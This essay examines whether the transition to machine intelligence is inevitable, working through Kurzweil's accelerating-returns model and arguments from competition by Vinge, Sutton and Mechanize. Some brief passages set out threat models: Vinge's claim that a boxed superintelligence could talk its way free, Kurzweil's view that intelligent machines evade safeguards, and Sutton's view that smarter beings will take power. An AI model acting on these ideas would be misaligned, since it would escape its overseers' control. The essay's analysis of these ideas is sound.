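# Whether the transition to machine intelligence is inevitable, and who steers it

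## What a transition to machine intelligence is, and what "inevitable" can mean

A transition to machine intelligence is a change after which machines do most of the world's thinking, either on their own or as parts joined to human brains. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), regards this as perhaps the first clear statement of the idea. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the prediction famous in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that technology continues biological evolution and speeds up as evolution does, and that most of our civilization's intelligence "will ultimately be nonbiological".

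Kurzweil presents the transition to machine intelligence as something that will happen. Other writers answer that companies, investors and governments decide whether and how it happens, or that the public still could decide. The disagreement is partly about facts of computing, history and rivalry, but much of it arises because writers use "transition" and "inevitable" to mean different things.

### Merger and replacement

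People debating the transition use two thresholds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. A superintelligence is a machine far better than the best people at nearly all of that work. Reaching either threshold would not complete the transition, because a single superintelligent machine could exist in a laboratory while people still did almost all of the world's thinking.

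The transition could happen by merger, with machines enhancing people until most of a person's mind runs on something other than neurons. Kurzweil expects this form, a shift from biological thinking to a hybrid of biological and non-biological thinking, with some of the machine part modelled on the brain. He denies that it would end biological intelligence, and he says that civilization "will remain human", though in a sense that no longer depends on biology. He thinks people who refuse enhancement would find the new intelligences behaving like servants, and that looking after these people would take up only a trivial part of the machines' capacity.

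In replacement, the machines stay separate from people and take over the work. *The future of AI is already written* (Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts software agents that fully substitute for human workers. The three founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy. Bostrom distinguishes two ways the human species could end, by turning into something else or by dying out with no successor. Merger carried far enough would be an example of the first. With replacement, people could die out, but they could also live on in comfort without much to do.

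Some cases could count as either merger or replacement. Bostrom describes uploading, in which engineers would scan a brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer, with memory and personality intact. This is an extreme merger if the upload is the same person, but a replacement if it is only a copy. The replacement would be fast, because copying a large piece of software takes minutes or hours.

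"Most of the world's intelligence" also needs a measure. Raw calculation is a poor one, because computers passed people at that long ago. Mark Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that such feats do not establish intelligence, and that philosophers such as John Searle and Colin McGinn have doubted whether a non-biological thing could be intelligent at all. Measuring mental work avoids that dispute. If machines do most of the world's research, planning and deciding, the transition has taken place, whether or not they understand what they are doing.

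### Whether, when, in what form, under whose control

A person can believe that AI's progress is inevitable and still think people can shape it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls the technology's progress "inexorable" but writes, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He says people can change the order in which they build things, the uses they choose, and the way AI reaches society.

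Barnett and his co-authors divide what is inevitable from what can be chosen in almost the opposite way. They call the choice between agents that replace workers and tools that assist them a false one, because the agents will be so much more useful that somebody will build them. In their view, a company can affect only the timing, by hastening the change or waiting for others to start it.

Who controls machine intelligence is a separate question from how the transition to it happens. Shareholders, a general or an elected government could control the same data center running the same model. *Human agency at stake*, an essay against fatalism, accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that what curtails human agency is unequal power, which lets some people's acts count for far more than others'. Steering, then, can mean making a lasting difference to whether, when or in what form the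 transition comes, or to who controls it and benefits. Evidence that somebody can steer in one of these respects is not evidence about the others. For example, a government that delays a technology by five years may have changed only when it arrives.

### Four senses of "inevitable"

In hearings on AI before the US Senate in 2023 and 2024, William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone can read the published algorithms. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the hearings, treats both remarks as signs of the same belief, that AI is inevitable. But Dally meant that nobody can take back published knowledge, while Blumenthal was making a political forecast. "Inevitable" has at least four senses in this debate.

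"Inevitable" can mean **fixed by natural law**, as an eclipse is, so that what people want has no bearing on whether the transition happens. Kurzweil comes closest to defending this view. Fisher and Severini trace how he extended his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang and came to call the Singularity our "destiny". The Singularity is his name for the point at which technological change becomes too fast for unaided people to follow. His claim needs an actual law, and a long run of regular growth does not by itself establish one. Fisher and Severini recall that the historian Henry Adams worked out a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled, and in 1909 predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Writers can also suggest this kind of inevitability without arguing for it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines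 an essay in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, begins the story of AI with people learning to "melt sand" for chips. This framing makes a long series of decisions and bets read like a natural process.

"Inevitable" can mean that history would reach the same outcome from almost any starting point, though by different routes. Barnett and his co-authors claim that whatever people choose now, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, because physics limits what works and economic incentives favor what is profitable. Nobody can rerun history to test this, and opinions differ on what would happen. Bostrom allows that in a second run the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time and place, or not at all. He also allows that technology may have real forks, where history could go either way with quite different results.

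"Inevitable" can mean certain unless technical progress stops. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture says that if efforts at scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", then people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The reasoning is that neglecting a field only delays it, because better instruments and theory from elsewhere eventually make the neglected step so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

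The conjecture is weaker than it looks. Bostrom gives two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to achieve with any amount of effort, or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even though research continued. The conjecture also applies only if research continues, and research might stop. It covers only which capabilities people will gain, so even a proof that it is true would show that people will be able to build a superintelligence but leave open how they would use it, or whether they would hand the world's thinking over to it at all. Still, the conjecture implies that it would be hard to prevent the transition forever by giving up the research. Every country and underground group would have to stop, and none could resume for tens of thousands of years or more.

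**An outcome can be unavoidable for each actor alone but avoidable for all of them together.** A fishing crew that stays in port to save the stock saves very few fish, because the other boats catch them. Each crew can truthfully say that the stock will collapse whatever it does, even though all the crews together could stop the collapse. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei described the arrival of powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable", and Quartz read the essay as an argument that the prize is too large for anyone inside the race to slow down reliably. That is a reason to doubt any one company's restraint, but a much weaker reason to doubt what a treaty could do. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues against the Mechanize founders that humanity is not a well-coordinated agent today but may become one, and that a civilization that acted on purpose could choose which technologies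 to develop.

Unlike the others, this last sense depends on what people believe. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it first.

### Technological determinism

Many of these claims rest on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and largely determines how society changes. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a strong form, in which technology follows its own course and dictates social change, from a weak one, in which society resists but technical momentum has more influence.

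The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in 1990 that people use the term "technological determinism" for three separate ideas. A review of the 1994 essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?* lists the labels he later gave them: normative, nomological and unintended consequence. On the normative account, technology seems to rule because a society has put efficiency and productivity above its other values. On the unintended-consequence account, inventions have effects that nobody foresaw and nobody controls. On the nomological account (from the Greek for "law"), the laws of nature and the present state of technology allow only one course of development, and societies adapt to it. Bimber held that only the nomological account deserves to be called technological determinism. A society could in principle revise its values, and an unforeseen effect was not necessarily inevitable.

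Much talk of inevitable AI looks normative by this test. The claim that firms will build whatever pays best, for example, depends on a society that lets them do so. The historian Rosalind Williams concluded in the same 1994 collection that "not machines but people create technological determinism."

Allan Dafoe, also a political scientist, defended part of the doctrine in a 2015 article. He observed that critics mostly use the word "determinism" to dismiss a view, and he proposed treating it as a family of claims that differ in how far technology develops independently of anyone's intentions and how far it shapes society. Whether such a claim holds depends above all on the scale of time and place. A historian who studies one laboratory over ten years finds choices, accidents and personalities everywhere, but many of their effects cancel out over centuries and whole continents.

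Dafoe also proposed a mechanism, which he called military–economic adaptationism. Groups are free to adopt or decline a technology, but some technologies make the groups that adopt them richer or stronger in war. Those groups grow, conquer their neighbours or find imitators, and the groups that declined must follow or lose ground. Over time, competition makes the surviving societies resemble one another, even though the technology itself never forced any group to adopt it. The mechanism is only as strong as the competition. Where rivalry is weak, or where one authority governs all the rivals, Dafoe's theory allows for the view of historians who describe technology as a social product.

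The mechanism also connects two of the senses of "inevitable". If no competitor can safely abstain alone, and nothing binds the competitors together, then they will develop much the same technologies from many historical starting points. Jedlička objects that such accounts leave out organised resistance and conflict. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Dafoe would presumably reply that those who stay outside tend to lose out to those who enter.

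### What "eventually" costs

People often argue that even if the transition is unlikely in any given year, it must happen eventually. Whether they are right depends on how the yearly chance changes over time.

Suppose that each year, if nobody has yet built a superintelligence, there is a 5% chance that somebody will. The chance that fifty years pass without one is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The chance that somebody builds one within fifty years is therefore about 92%, and within a century it is above 99%.

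Suppose the yearly chance instead starts at the same 5% but shrinks by a tenth every year, to 4.5%, then 4.05%, and so on. The chance that a first build never happens is then 0.95 × 0.955 × 0.9595 × ..., which levels off near 0.60 rather than falling to zero. The chance of a first build is only about 40% over all of time, and nearly all of that chance falls within the first fifty years.

In general, if *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ … are the yearly chances, each below one, the chance of never is

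(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃) …

and it reaches zero exactly when the sum of the *p*'s grows without limit. Bostrom uses the same condition for a civilization that keeps collapsing and recovering: the pattern ends with probability one unless the chance of a break shrinks to zero fast enough. A floor under the yearly chance, however low, makes the sum grow forever. A very slow decline does too, but then "eventually" may be of little interest. If the chance is 5% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the event is certain in the long run, and yet reaching even odds takes more than half a million years.

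So we can easily conclude that the transition will happen eventually only if the yearly chance stays above some fixed minimum. Cheaper computers and continued rivalry would help keep it there. A stable political order that got better each year at preventing anyone from building machine intelligence would keep lowering the chance, and Bostrom mentions such an order, backed by surveillance, as one way technology could stand still. Both of the main cases above start at 5%, so nobody could tell them apart from the first year alone.

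### Where AI stands in December 2026

The transition has not happened, though machines do a growing share of skilled mental work. More than a billion people use AI, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that public models can complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. They still fall short of AGI as defined above. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and reported the same month that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In January, Amodei forecast that if AI's exponential improvement continues, "which is not certain", AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

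### A map of the positions

Fisher and Severini sort positions in the debate by confidence. Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil and the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, hold that AI will inevitably transform society. Weak transformationalists, such as Bostrom, think this is likely. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute the shape of the growth curve. The forecaster Theodore Modis, for example, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-shaped curve, which levels off, for endless exponential growth. Strong skeptics, such as the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead.

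Views about who can steer the transition don't depend neatly on where people fall on that scale. The Mechanize founders think people can choose almost nothing about the transition except its speed. Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that differential technological development, which means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones, is achievable. Amodei's view is between theirs, since he thinks people can change the route but not the destination.

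Several camps combine a fatalistic diagnosis with a call to act. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, argues that only drastic intervention can prevent catastrophe. The investor Marc Andreessen rejects technological determinism in theory and believes markets are the only route to prosperity. The Distributed AI Research Institute, a group critical of the large AI companies, expects AI to entrench existing inequalities unless communities organise to redirect it. Both institutes treat the outcome as inevitable only if people do not act together to change it.

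## Kurzweil's argument that technology continues evolution

Kurzweil proposes the law of accelerating returns as the natural law behind the transition to machine intelligence. He argues that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage produces the tools for the next. He set out this reasoning and a small mathematical model in his 2001 essay, then expanded the argument into a book, *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), in which he also corrected the model.

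### From cells to chips

Kurzweil regards evolution and technology as a single process in which each stage builds on the last and finds faster means. Early life came to store its designs in DNA, which gave evolution a record of what had worked. Much later, evolution produced a species with a reasoning brain and a versatile thumb, and that species made tools and used them to make better ones. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now they design each generation of computers on the one before. Kurzweil sees the steps getting shorter throughout. The first cells took billions of years, the big changes in animal body plans took tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, and a major new technology now takes a few years to spread.

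He also puts a number on the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the first decade of this century brings twenty years' worth of progress at the pace of 2000, the second brings forty, and the tenth brings about ten thousand, for a total of roughly 20,000 years' worth over the century. This estimate is the weakest part of his evidence, because nobody knows how to measure a year's worth of progress, and people who compile lists of milestones remember recent events in far more detail than ancient ones. His evidence from computing is better because people can count calculations and dollars.

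Kurzweil accepts that no single method improves forever. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off, much as rabbits in Australia multiplied until food and space ran short. But as a method nears its limit, research money moves to the alternatives, and usually one of them already works in some small market. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller. By then transistors were selling well in portable radios, and computer makers switched to them. If each new S-curve is steeper and higher than the last, the series looks like one exponential overall.

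He counts five such methods in computing since 1890: the electromechanical calculators of the US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth. Kurzweil plotted 49 twentieth-century machines by price-performance, the amount of computation a fixed sum buys. The amount doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2000.

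The trend has survived four changes of method, which is a good reason to expect it to survive another. But it isn't a law, because nothing about relays guaranteed that somebody would invent the transistor, and four successes are too few to estimate the chance of a failure well.

Kurzweil argues that the resources behind an evolutionary process are "relatively unbounded", in reply to critics who say that every exponential eventually runs out of resources. One resource is the process's own growing store of tools and designs. The other is the disorder of its surroundings, which keeps supplying new variations to try. In biology these come from mutations and changing climates, and in technology from human ingenuity and shifting markets. He grants that matter and energy set a final limit on computation but doesn't expect anyone to get near it for most of this century. Neither of his two resources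 is money, electricity or factory space, which are what chipmakers run short of, although money does appear in his model.

### The model

Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power:

*V* = c₁*W*

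d*W*/d*t* = c₂*V*

Putting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = c₁c₂*W*. Knowledge grows at a speed proportional to itself, like a bank balance with compound interest, and the solution is an exponential:

*W* = *W*₀ e^(c₁c₂*t*)

The result depends heavily on the assumption of proportionality. Kurzweil considers this assumption cautious because independent inventions, such as a better circuit and a better processor design, multiply one another's effects. In the 2005 appendix he tries stronger feedback, with knowledge growing at a speed proportional to *W*^*a*. For any *a* above one, knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date, and he rejects this because matter and energy appear to be finite. But *a* could also be below one, if discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Growth is then slower than any exponential. If *a* is one half, knowledge eventually grows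 only as the square of time. Kurzweil's model therefore assumes exponential growth, and the support for it has to come from the data.

His data bend upward even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would be a straight line. To explain the bend he adds spending on computation, *N*, which grows exponentially too:

d*W*/d*t* = c₂*NV*, with *N* = c₃e^(c₄*t*)

Kurzweil then made a mistake in the algebra. The final formula in the 2001 essay has the form

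*V* = *A* × (*B*^(*Ct*))^(*Dt*)

and he calls it a double exponential, meaning an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula is really *A* × *B*^(*CDt*²), and its exponent grows only as the square of time. The squares run 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, while repeated doubling gives 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64. The two look alike for a few steps and then separate.

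His assumptions do lead to a double exponential if we solve them correctly. Substituting for *V* and *N* gives d*W*/d*t* = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄*t*)*W*. Dividing both sides by *W* and integrating gives, with *K* a constant,

*W* = *K* exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄*t*)]

which is the form that Kurzweil printed in 2005.

### The fitted curve

The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century machines is separate from this derivation, and it was a true double exponential from the start. In calculations per second per $1,000, it is

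10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900, the inner power is 1, so the formula gives 10^(6 − 11), or 10⁻⁵ calculations per second, which is about one a day. For 2000, it gives 10^(20.4 − 11), or about 2.5 billion per second. For 2026, the inner power is 3.4^1.26, or about 4.67, and the formula gives roughly 10¹⁷ per second, much more than $1,000 of hardware delivers today.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Time to double at that point |
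|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2026 | about 10¹⁷ | 0.9 years |

A close fit to past data doesn't show which curve to extend into the future. If we draw the mistaken formula, with its *t*², through the same values as Kurzweil's curve for 1900, 1950 and 2000, it stays within a factor of about 1.5 of his curve for the whole century. The two would be hard to distinguish using scattered data from 49 machines. By 2045 the mistaken formula's curve is lower by a factor of about 800, but both curves grow so fast that it reaches any given level only about a decade later.

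From 2000 onward, Kurzweil also changes his unit, counting the simple calculations at the connections of a neural network, which he takes to be at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones. He estimates that a factor of 100 equals about six years of progress.

A larger problem is that the corrected model doesn't produce Kurzweil's curve, which fits the twentieth century. In the model, the growth rate of computing power itself grows at c₄, the growth rate of spending. In the fitted curve, it grows by about 1.2% a year. Yet Kurzweil reports that the semiconductor industry's revenue grew by 18% a year from 1958 to 2002. If spending grew that fast, the growth rate of computing power should have risen more than a thousandfold over those years, but on his own figures it roughly doubled. The model can match the curve only if extra spending adds very little knowledge, so that doubling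 it speeds up learning by about 5%.

### The dates, and why he expects merger

Kurzweil gets his dates by comparing the curve with an estimate of the brain's computing speed. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much in about 2023. Ten billion brains would perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, which he expected $1,000 to buy by the mid-2040s. With the world spending about $1 trillion a year on computation, one year's new machines would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains together. He therefore dates the Singularity to 2045.

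Kurzweil's own formula doesn't reach 10²⁶ until about 2049, but neither that four-year gap nor a much larger error matters much to his argument. If each neuron were a thousand times more complex than he assumed, the delay would be about nine years, and a factor of a million would make it about seventeen. So anyone who accepts the curve can't reject the conclusion just because the brain is complex.

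Kurzweil acknowledges that hardware alone doesn't think. He expected engineers to get the software mainly by scanning the brain and copying its methods, and he argued that the brain's design must be fairly compact, since the human genome compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. He also described training neural networks and having them read the world's literature, which is closer to how today's AI was developed.

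Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps his forecasts of human-level computer intelligence in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, according to *„Profetul” singularității*, an article from the Romanian news agency Mediafax. At the HumanX conference in San Francisco, he said he expects AGI by 2029 at the latest, Cha Min-ju (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper *Kukmin Ilbo*. Kurzweil also said that from 2032 medicine will give people back a year of life expectancy for every year they live, and that AI's benefits will outweigh harms such as unemployment.

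Kurzweil expects this process to end in a merger of humans and machines, partly because biological thinking has stopped growing. He puts the human race at 10²⁶ calculations per second and sees no way for that figure to rise much, even with genetic engineering. Machines can also copy what they learn. His engineers spent years training one computer to recognize speech, and any other computer could then load the result in seconds. People who want those advantages will have to connect themselves to machines. He expects them to use nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller, which would travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate with neurons. Unlike today's surgical implants for Parkinson's disease, nanobots could work at billions of places at once and leave the body on command.

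Kurzweil expects a machine part inside the brain to at least double in capability every year. If it started by doing a thousandth of a person's thinking, it would overtake the biological part in about ten years. People would become mostly machine without having to decide to, by accepting a series of treatments and upgrades that were each attractive in themselves.

The growth of computing is weaker evidence than Kurzweil suggests that humans will merge with machines. The same growth is consistent with machines staying separate and doing the work without us. Kurzweil himself expects some fully non-biological minds to exist alongside enhanced people. Merger will be the main result only if brain interfaces arrive in time and a person joined to a machine is worth more than the machine alone, and growth in computing isn't evidence for either condition.

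### Moravec and Dick

The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a similar forecast by plotting a different but overlapping set of computers. Kurzweil reprints the chart because its trend lines also get steeper with time. But Moravec expected intelligent robots to replace humans. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described them as humanity's offspring, who would inherit our culture and in time leave us behind.

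Steven Dick, a historian of science who later became NASA's chief historian, applied the idea to the universe. In 2003 he proposed that the drive to improve and preserve intelligence is the central force in cultural evolution. He concluded that civilizations much older than ours would probably have turned from biology to machines, and he called the result a postbiological universe.

Kurzweil starts from nearly the same premise and concludes that we are probably alone. He argues that a species that invents computers fills its surroundings with machine intelligence within a few centuries and then spreads at close to the speed of light. Astronomers have found no trace of this, so he infers that nobody else has got as far as we have. But the sky would look just as empty if other civilizations had invented computers and then stalled or chosen to stop. Kurzweil and Dick are also generalizing from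 a single planet, where the transition hasn't finished.

### Slumps and regulation

Kurzweil believes that ordinary upheavals have little effect on technological progress, as would be expected if it follows a law. He calls the Great Depression a minor blip and says that after each slump the economy ends up exactly where it would have been without one. When the internet boom collapsed, shares lost more than $2 trillion in value, yet online sales to consumers climbed smoothly from $1.8 billion in 1997 to $70 billion in 2002, and computing kept getting cheaper. He explains that tens of thousands of separate projects push technology forward, each for its own commercial reason, so the failure of any one has little visible effect. His 49 machines also span two world wars, but this is weaker evidence that technology advances regardless of events, because governments at war paid for some of those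 machines.

In his model, however, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to spending, so a slump would have a lasting effect. If computing power were doubling every two years and spending then halved for a decade, computing power would double two and a half times instead of five, and would finish the decade at less than a fifth of the level it was heading for. Even if spending then returned to its old path, computing power would stay at that fraction of its own old path, because nothing in the model makes up the lost growth. Whoever controls the spending can therefore change at least the timing of everything that follows.

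Kurzweil also says that regulation has had no measurable effect on his trends. When the US government restricted funding for embryonic stem cell research, scientists turned to other methods, such as converting skin cells directly into other types, and California's voters approved $3 billion for the restricted work. This shows how easily research can get around a narrow obstacle in one country. In the same book, however, he complains that Greenpeace and its allies delayed Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, by at least five years, and that American drug approval delays new treatments by five to ten years. He regards such delays as tragic and temporary, but they show that people can affect how soon a technology arrives.

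### The exchange with Bill Joy

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. He feared that students would be able to design deadly germs in college laboratories, that self-replicating machines would escape control, and that robots more intelligent than people might not stay friendly. He proposed relinquishment, which means giving up research in a field because of its dangers. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real. He had drawn Joy's attention to them himself, and he often defended Joy against experts who thought such machines were a century away. But he disagreed with Joy about how much research to give up.

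Kurzweil argued that giving up whole fields would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations." It would also mean telling cancer patients that researchers were abandoning their cures. He doubted that it was possible, since there is no single nanotechnology project to cancel. Many industries are making things smaller for their own reasons, and this leads to nanotechnology. A ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would hold all the expertise. Kurzweil later added that only a worldwide totalitarian state could enforce one.

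The "economic suicide" argument applies to a country that stops while its rivals continue, but it has little bearing on a halt that all of them observe. The warning about underground work is strong for germs, which a small group can grow in a hidden room, but weaker for work that needs chip factories and large data centers.

Kurzweil did support what he called fine-grained relinquishment. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, that engineers should not build anything that can copy itself in the natural environment. He also liked the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which a machine can copy itself only after receiving codes from a secure central server. He cited computer viruses as a precedent, estimating that programmers had contained them well enough to keep the damage below a tenth of one percent of the benefit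 of computers and networks.

Kurzweil has no equivalent safeguard for AI. The broadcast architecture works because the machines it restrains are not intelligent, and he says an intelligent machine would find a way around such barriers. His middle course between banning a field and leaving it alone therefore covers germs and nanobots but not AI, the technology most important to the transition.

### An open market, and machines that "will be us"

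In chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argues that the best way to get AI with widely shared human values is to develop it through a free market, in small steps that each have to win acceptance from buyers. He considers secret government programs more dangerous. He expects people to build AI into their society, and eventually into their own bodies and brains, so "it will reflect our values because it will be us." He therefore wants society to promote liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge now, so that the machines inherit them. He admits that the strategy is vague and not foolproof, and that there is no absolute protection against a hostile AI.

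On this account, millions of customers steer the technology. But Kurzweil's own experience of selling speech-recognition software shows that they shape products and decide little else. Each slightly more intelligent version outsold the one before, the previous version sold for perhaps a quarter of the price, and his company couldn't give away the one before that. A rival that fell behind went out of business. Buyers were choosing the better program, not whether machines should come to understand speech, and the overall direction followed from their choices without anyone having voted on it. The claim that the machines "will be us" also depends on humans merging with them. It is no comfort if the machines replace us, and even merged minds might not keep the values they started with.

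Kurzweil presents accelerating returns as a pattern that has run since the first cells. His appeal to markets makes it a different kind of law, because he also calls it "fundamentally an economic theory" and names competition in the marketplace as the main force behind it. He writes that to stop the progression, we would have to "repeal capitalism and every vestige of economic competition."

Kurzweil tries to link technology to biological evolution by saying that economic pressure does for technology what survival does for living things. But markets, unlike natural selection, depend on property law, patents, public funding and rules about what firms may sell. Legislatures have changed all of these many times without abolishing capitalism. The comparison also risks being circular. Kurzweil says evolution increases "order", meaning information that fits a purpose, and suggests measuring order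 in technology by economic success. By that measure, whatever sells counts as progress, and a market that rewarded different products would have produced progress in a different direction.

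## The argument that competition makes the transition unavoidable

Kurzweil names competition as the main force behind accelerating returns. Other writers drop his exponential curve and argue from competition alone. They claim that nobody steers the transition to machine intelligence, because if one developer holds back, a rival will build it. Whether computing power doubles every year or every five years matters little to this argument, which requires only that intelligent machines are useful in business and war and that no authority has power over all the competitors.

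### Vinge on bans

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium, Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that competition makes the transition to machine intelligence unavoidable. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also considered how it might never come. A single neuron might do far more computing than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of 1992 were perhaps ten billion times too weak to match a brain. Chip designs would then become too complex for engineers to automate, hardware would stop improving, and people would live in a golden age without further progress.

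Vinge argued that if superhuman intelligence is possible, somebody will build it. Every advance in automation gives its owner an edge in business, war or even art, so a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first." He thought the same pressure would defeat attempts to make the machines safe. Rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine harmless would also make it less able than an unrestricted one, which competitors would prefer. Locking the machine up would fail too, since a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise advice that, if followed, would also set it free.

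Vinge believed that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it. But his reasoning, like Kurzweil's warning of "economic suicide", applies only when one country stops alone, not when all countries stop together.

Vinge is more persuasive when he argues that there are many routes to superhuman intelligence. Besides AI, he listed computer networks that "wake up", connections between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the brain. He expected amplifying human intelligence to be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because people already have the parts that are hardest to build. Amplification also advances whenever people get better at finding and sharing information, even if nobody calls it that. A legislature can define and forbid an AI project, but it would struggle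 to forbid better search tools. So even if a ban on AI held perfectly, the world might still be heading toward a merger of people and machines, provided that amplification can go as far as AI can.

Vinge treats the arrival of superhuman intelligence as unavoidable but thinks people can partly shape its form. He wrote that small things trigger even the largest avalanches and that humans have the freedom to set the initial conditions, though they may not know which nudge is the right one.

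### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial, error and reward. In September 2025 he set out a more explicit argument in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Sutton considers it inevitable that either AI or humans augmented by AI will succeed us, for four reasons:

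1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The world has no single government today, but Sutton's argument needs this to remain true until the succession is complete. If each year there were a 5% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence and an independent 1% chance that states create a body able to prevent it, the chance that states create the body first would be about 16%. If the 1% were 3%, it would be about 36%. These figures are invented, but on any such figures the present lack of a world authority makes succession likely rather than certain. Sutton also relies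 on governments disagreeing about how to run the world, but governments that disagree about that might still agree about one technology.

The prediction that researchers will figure out intelligence would be false if thinking depended on something machines cannot reproduce, or if research stopped first. The first possibility is hard to believe, at least for ability as opposed to consciousness, because machines already do so much skilled mental work. But the succession could happen even if researchers never figured out intelligence. Sutton thinks large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are a dead end because they imitate what people say and do not learn from the consequences of their actions. If he is wrong, companies might reach superintelligence by enlarging these models, even though nobody understands them.

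Researchers would stop at the human level if machines could go no further, or if they chose to stop. It would be an odd coincidence if the limit for machines were exactly the human level. In the interview, Patel points to the board game Go, where the program AlphaGo surpassed every human player and its successor AlphaZero then beat AlphaGo every time. Improving a machine doesn't become less profitable once it matches a person, so most builders would stop only if something made all of them stop together. Sutton's confidence that they won't stop therefore rests largely on his claim that nobody governs humanity as a whole, and adds little as a separate reason.

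Sutton's claim that power follows intelligence would be false if power depended more on legal ownership, armed force or numbers. Humans dominate other animals largely through intelligence, which supports his claim, but the link is much looser among humans. Sutton notes that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs. The few who do were not chosen for their intelligence. People might keep control of far more intelligent machines by owning them, or ownership might give them little control by then.

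If all four claims are true, and the first stays true for long enough, then beings more intelligent than today's humans will end up with most of the power. Sutton's conclusion covers both merger and replacement, and he says it includes both good and bad outcomes. He also thinks that change should be voluntary, but his argument starts from the absence of any authority that could prevent the succession, and without one, nobody can make sure that people consent to it.

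### The stream and the ship's captain

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, published their essay the following month. They write that humanity is more like a stream running down into a valley than like a ship's captain who picks a destination, as people like to imagine. In their comparison, barriers can delay the water but cannot stop it from reaching the valley floor.

The founders begin by pointing out that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before people could grind lenses, or an electric light before they could generate electricity. The founders say that people discover this "tech tree" rather than design it. They argue that once the earlier inventions exist, the next one follows quickly, because physics usually allows only one efficient solution and somebody stands to profit from finding it. As evidence, they cite inventions that several people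 made independently at about the same time, and similar technologies in societies that had no contact. They also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

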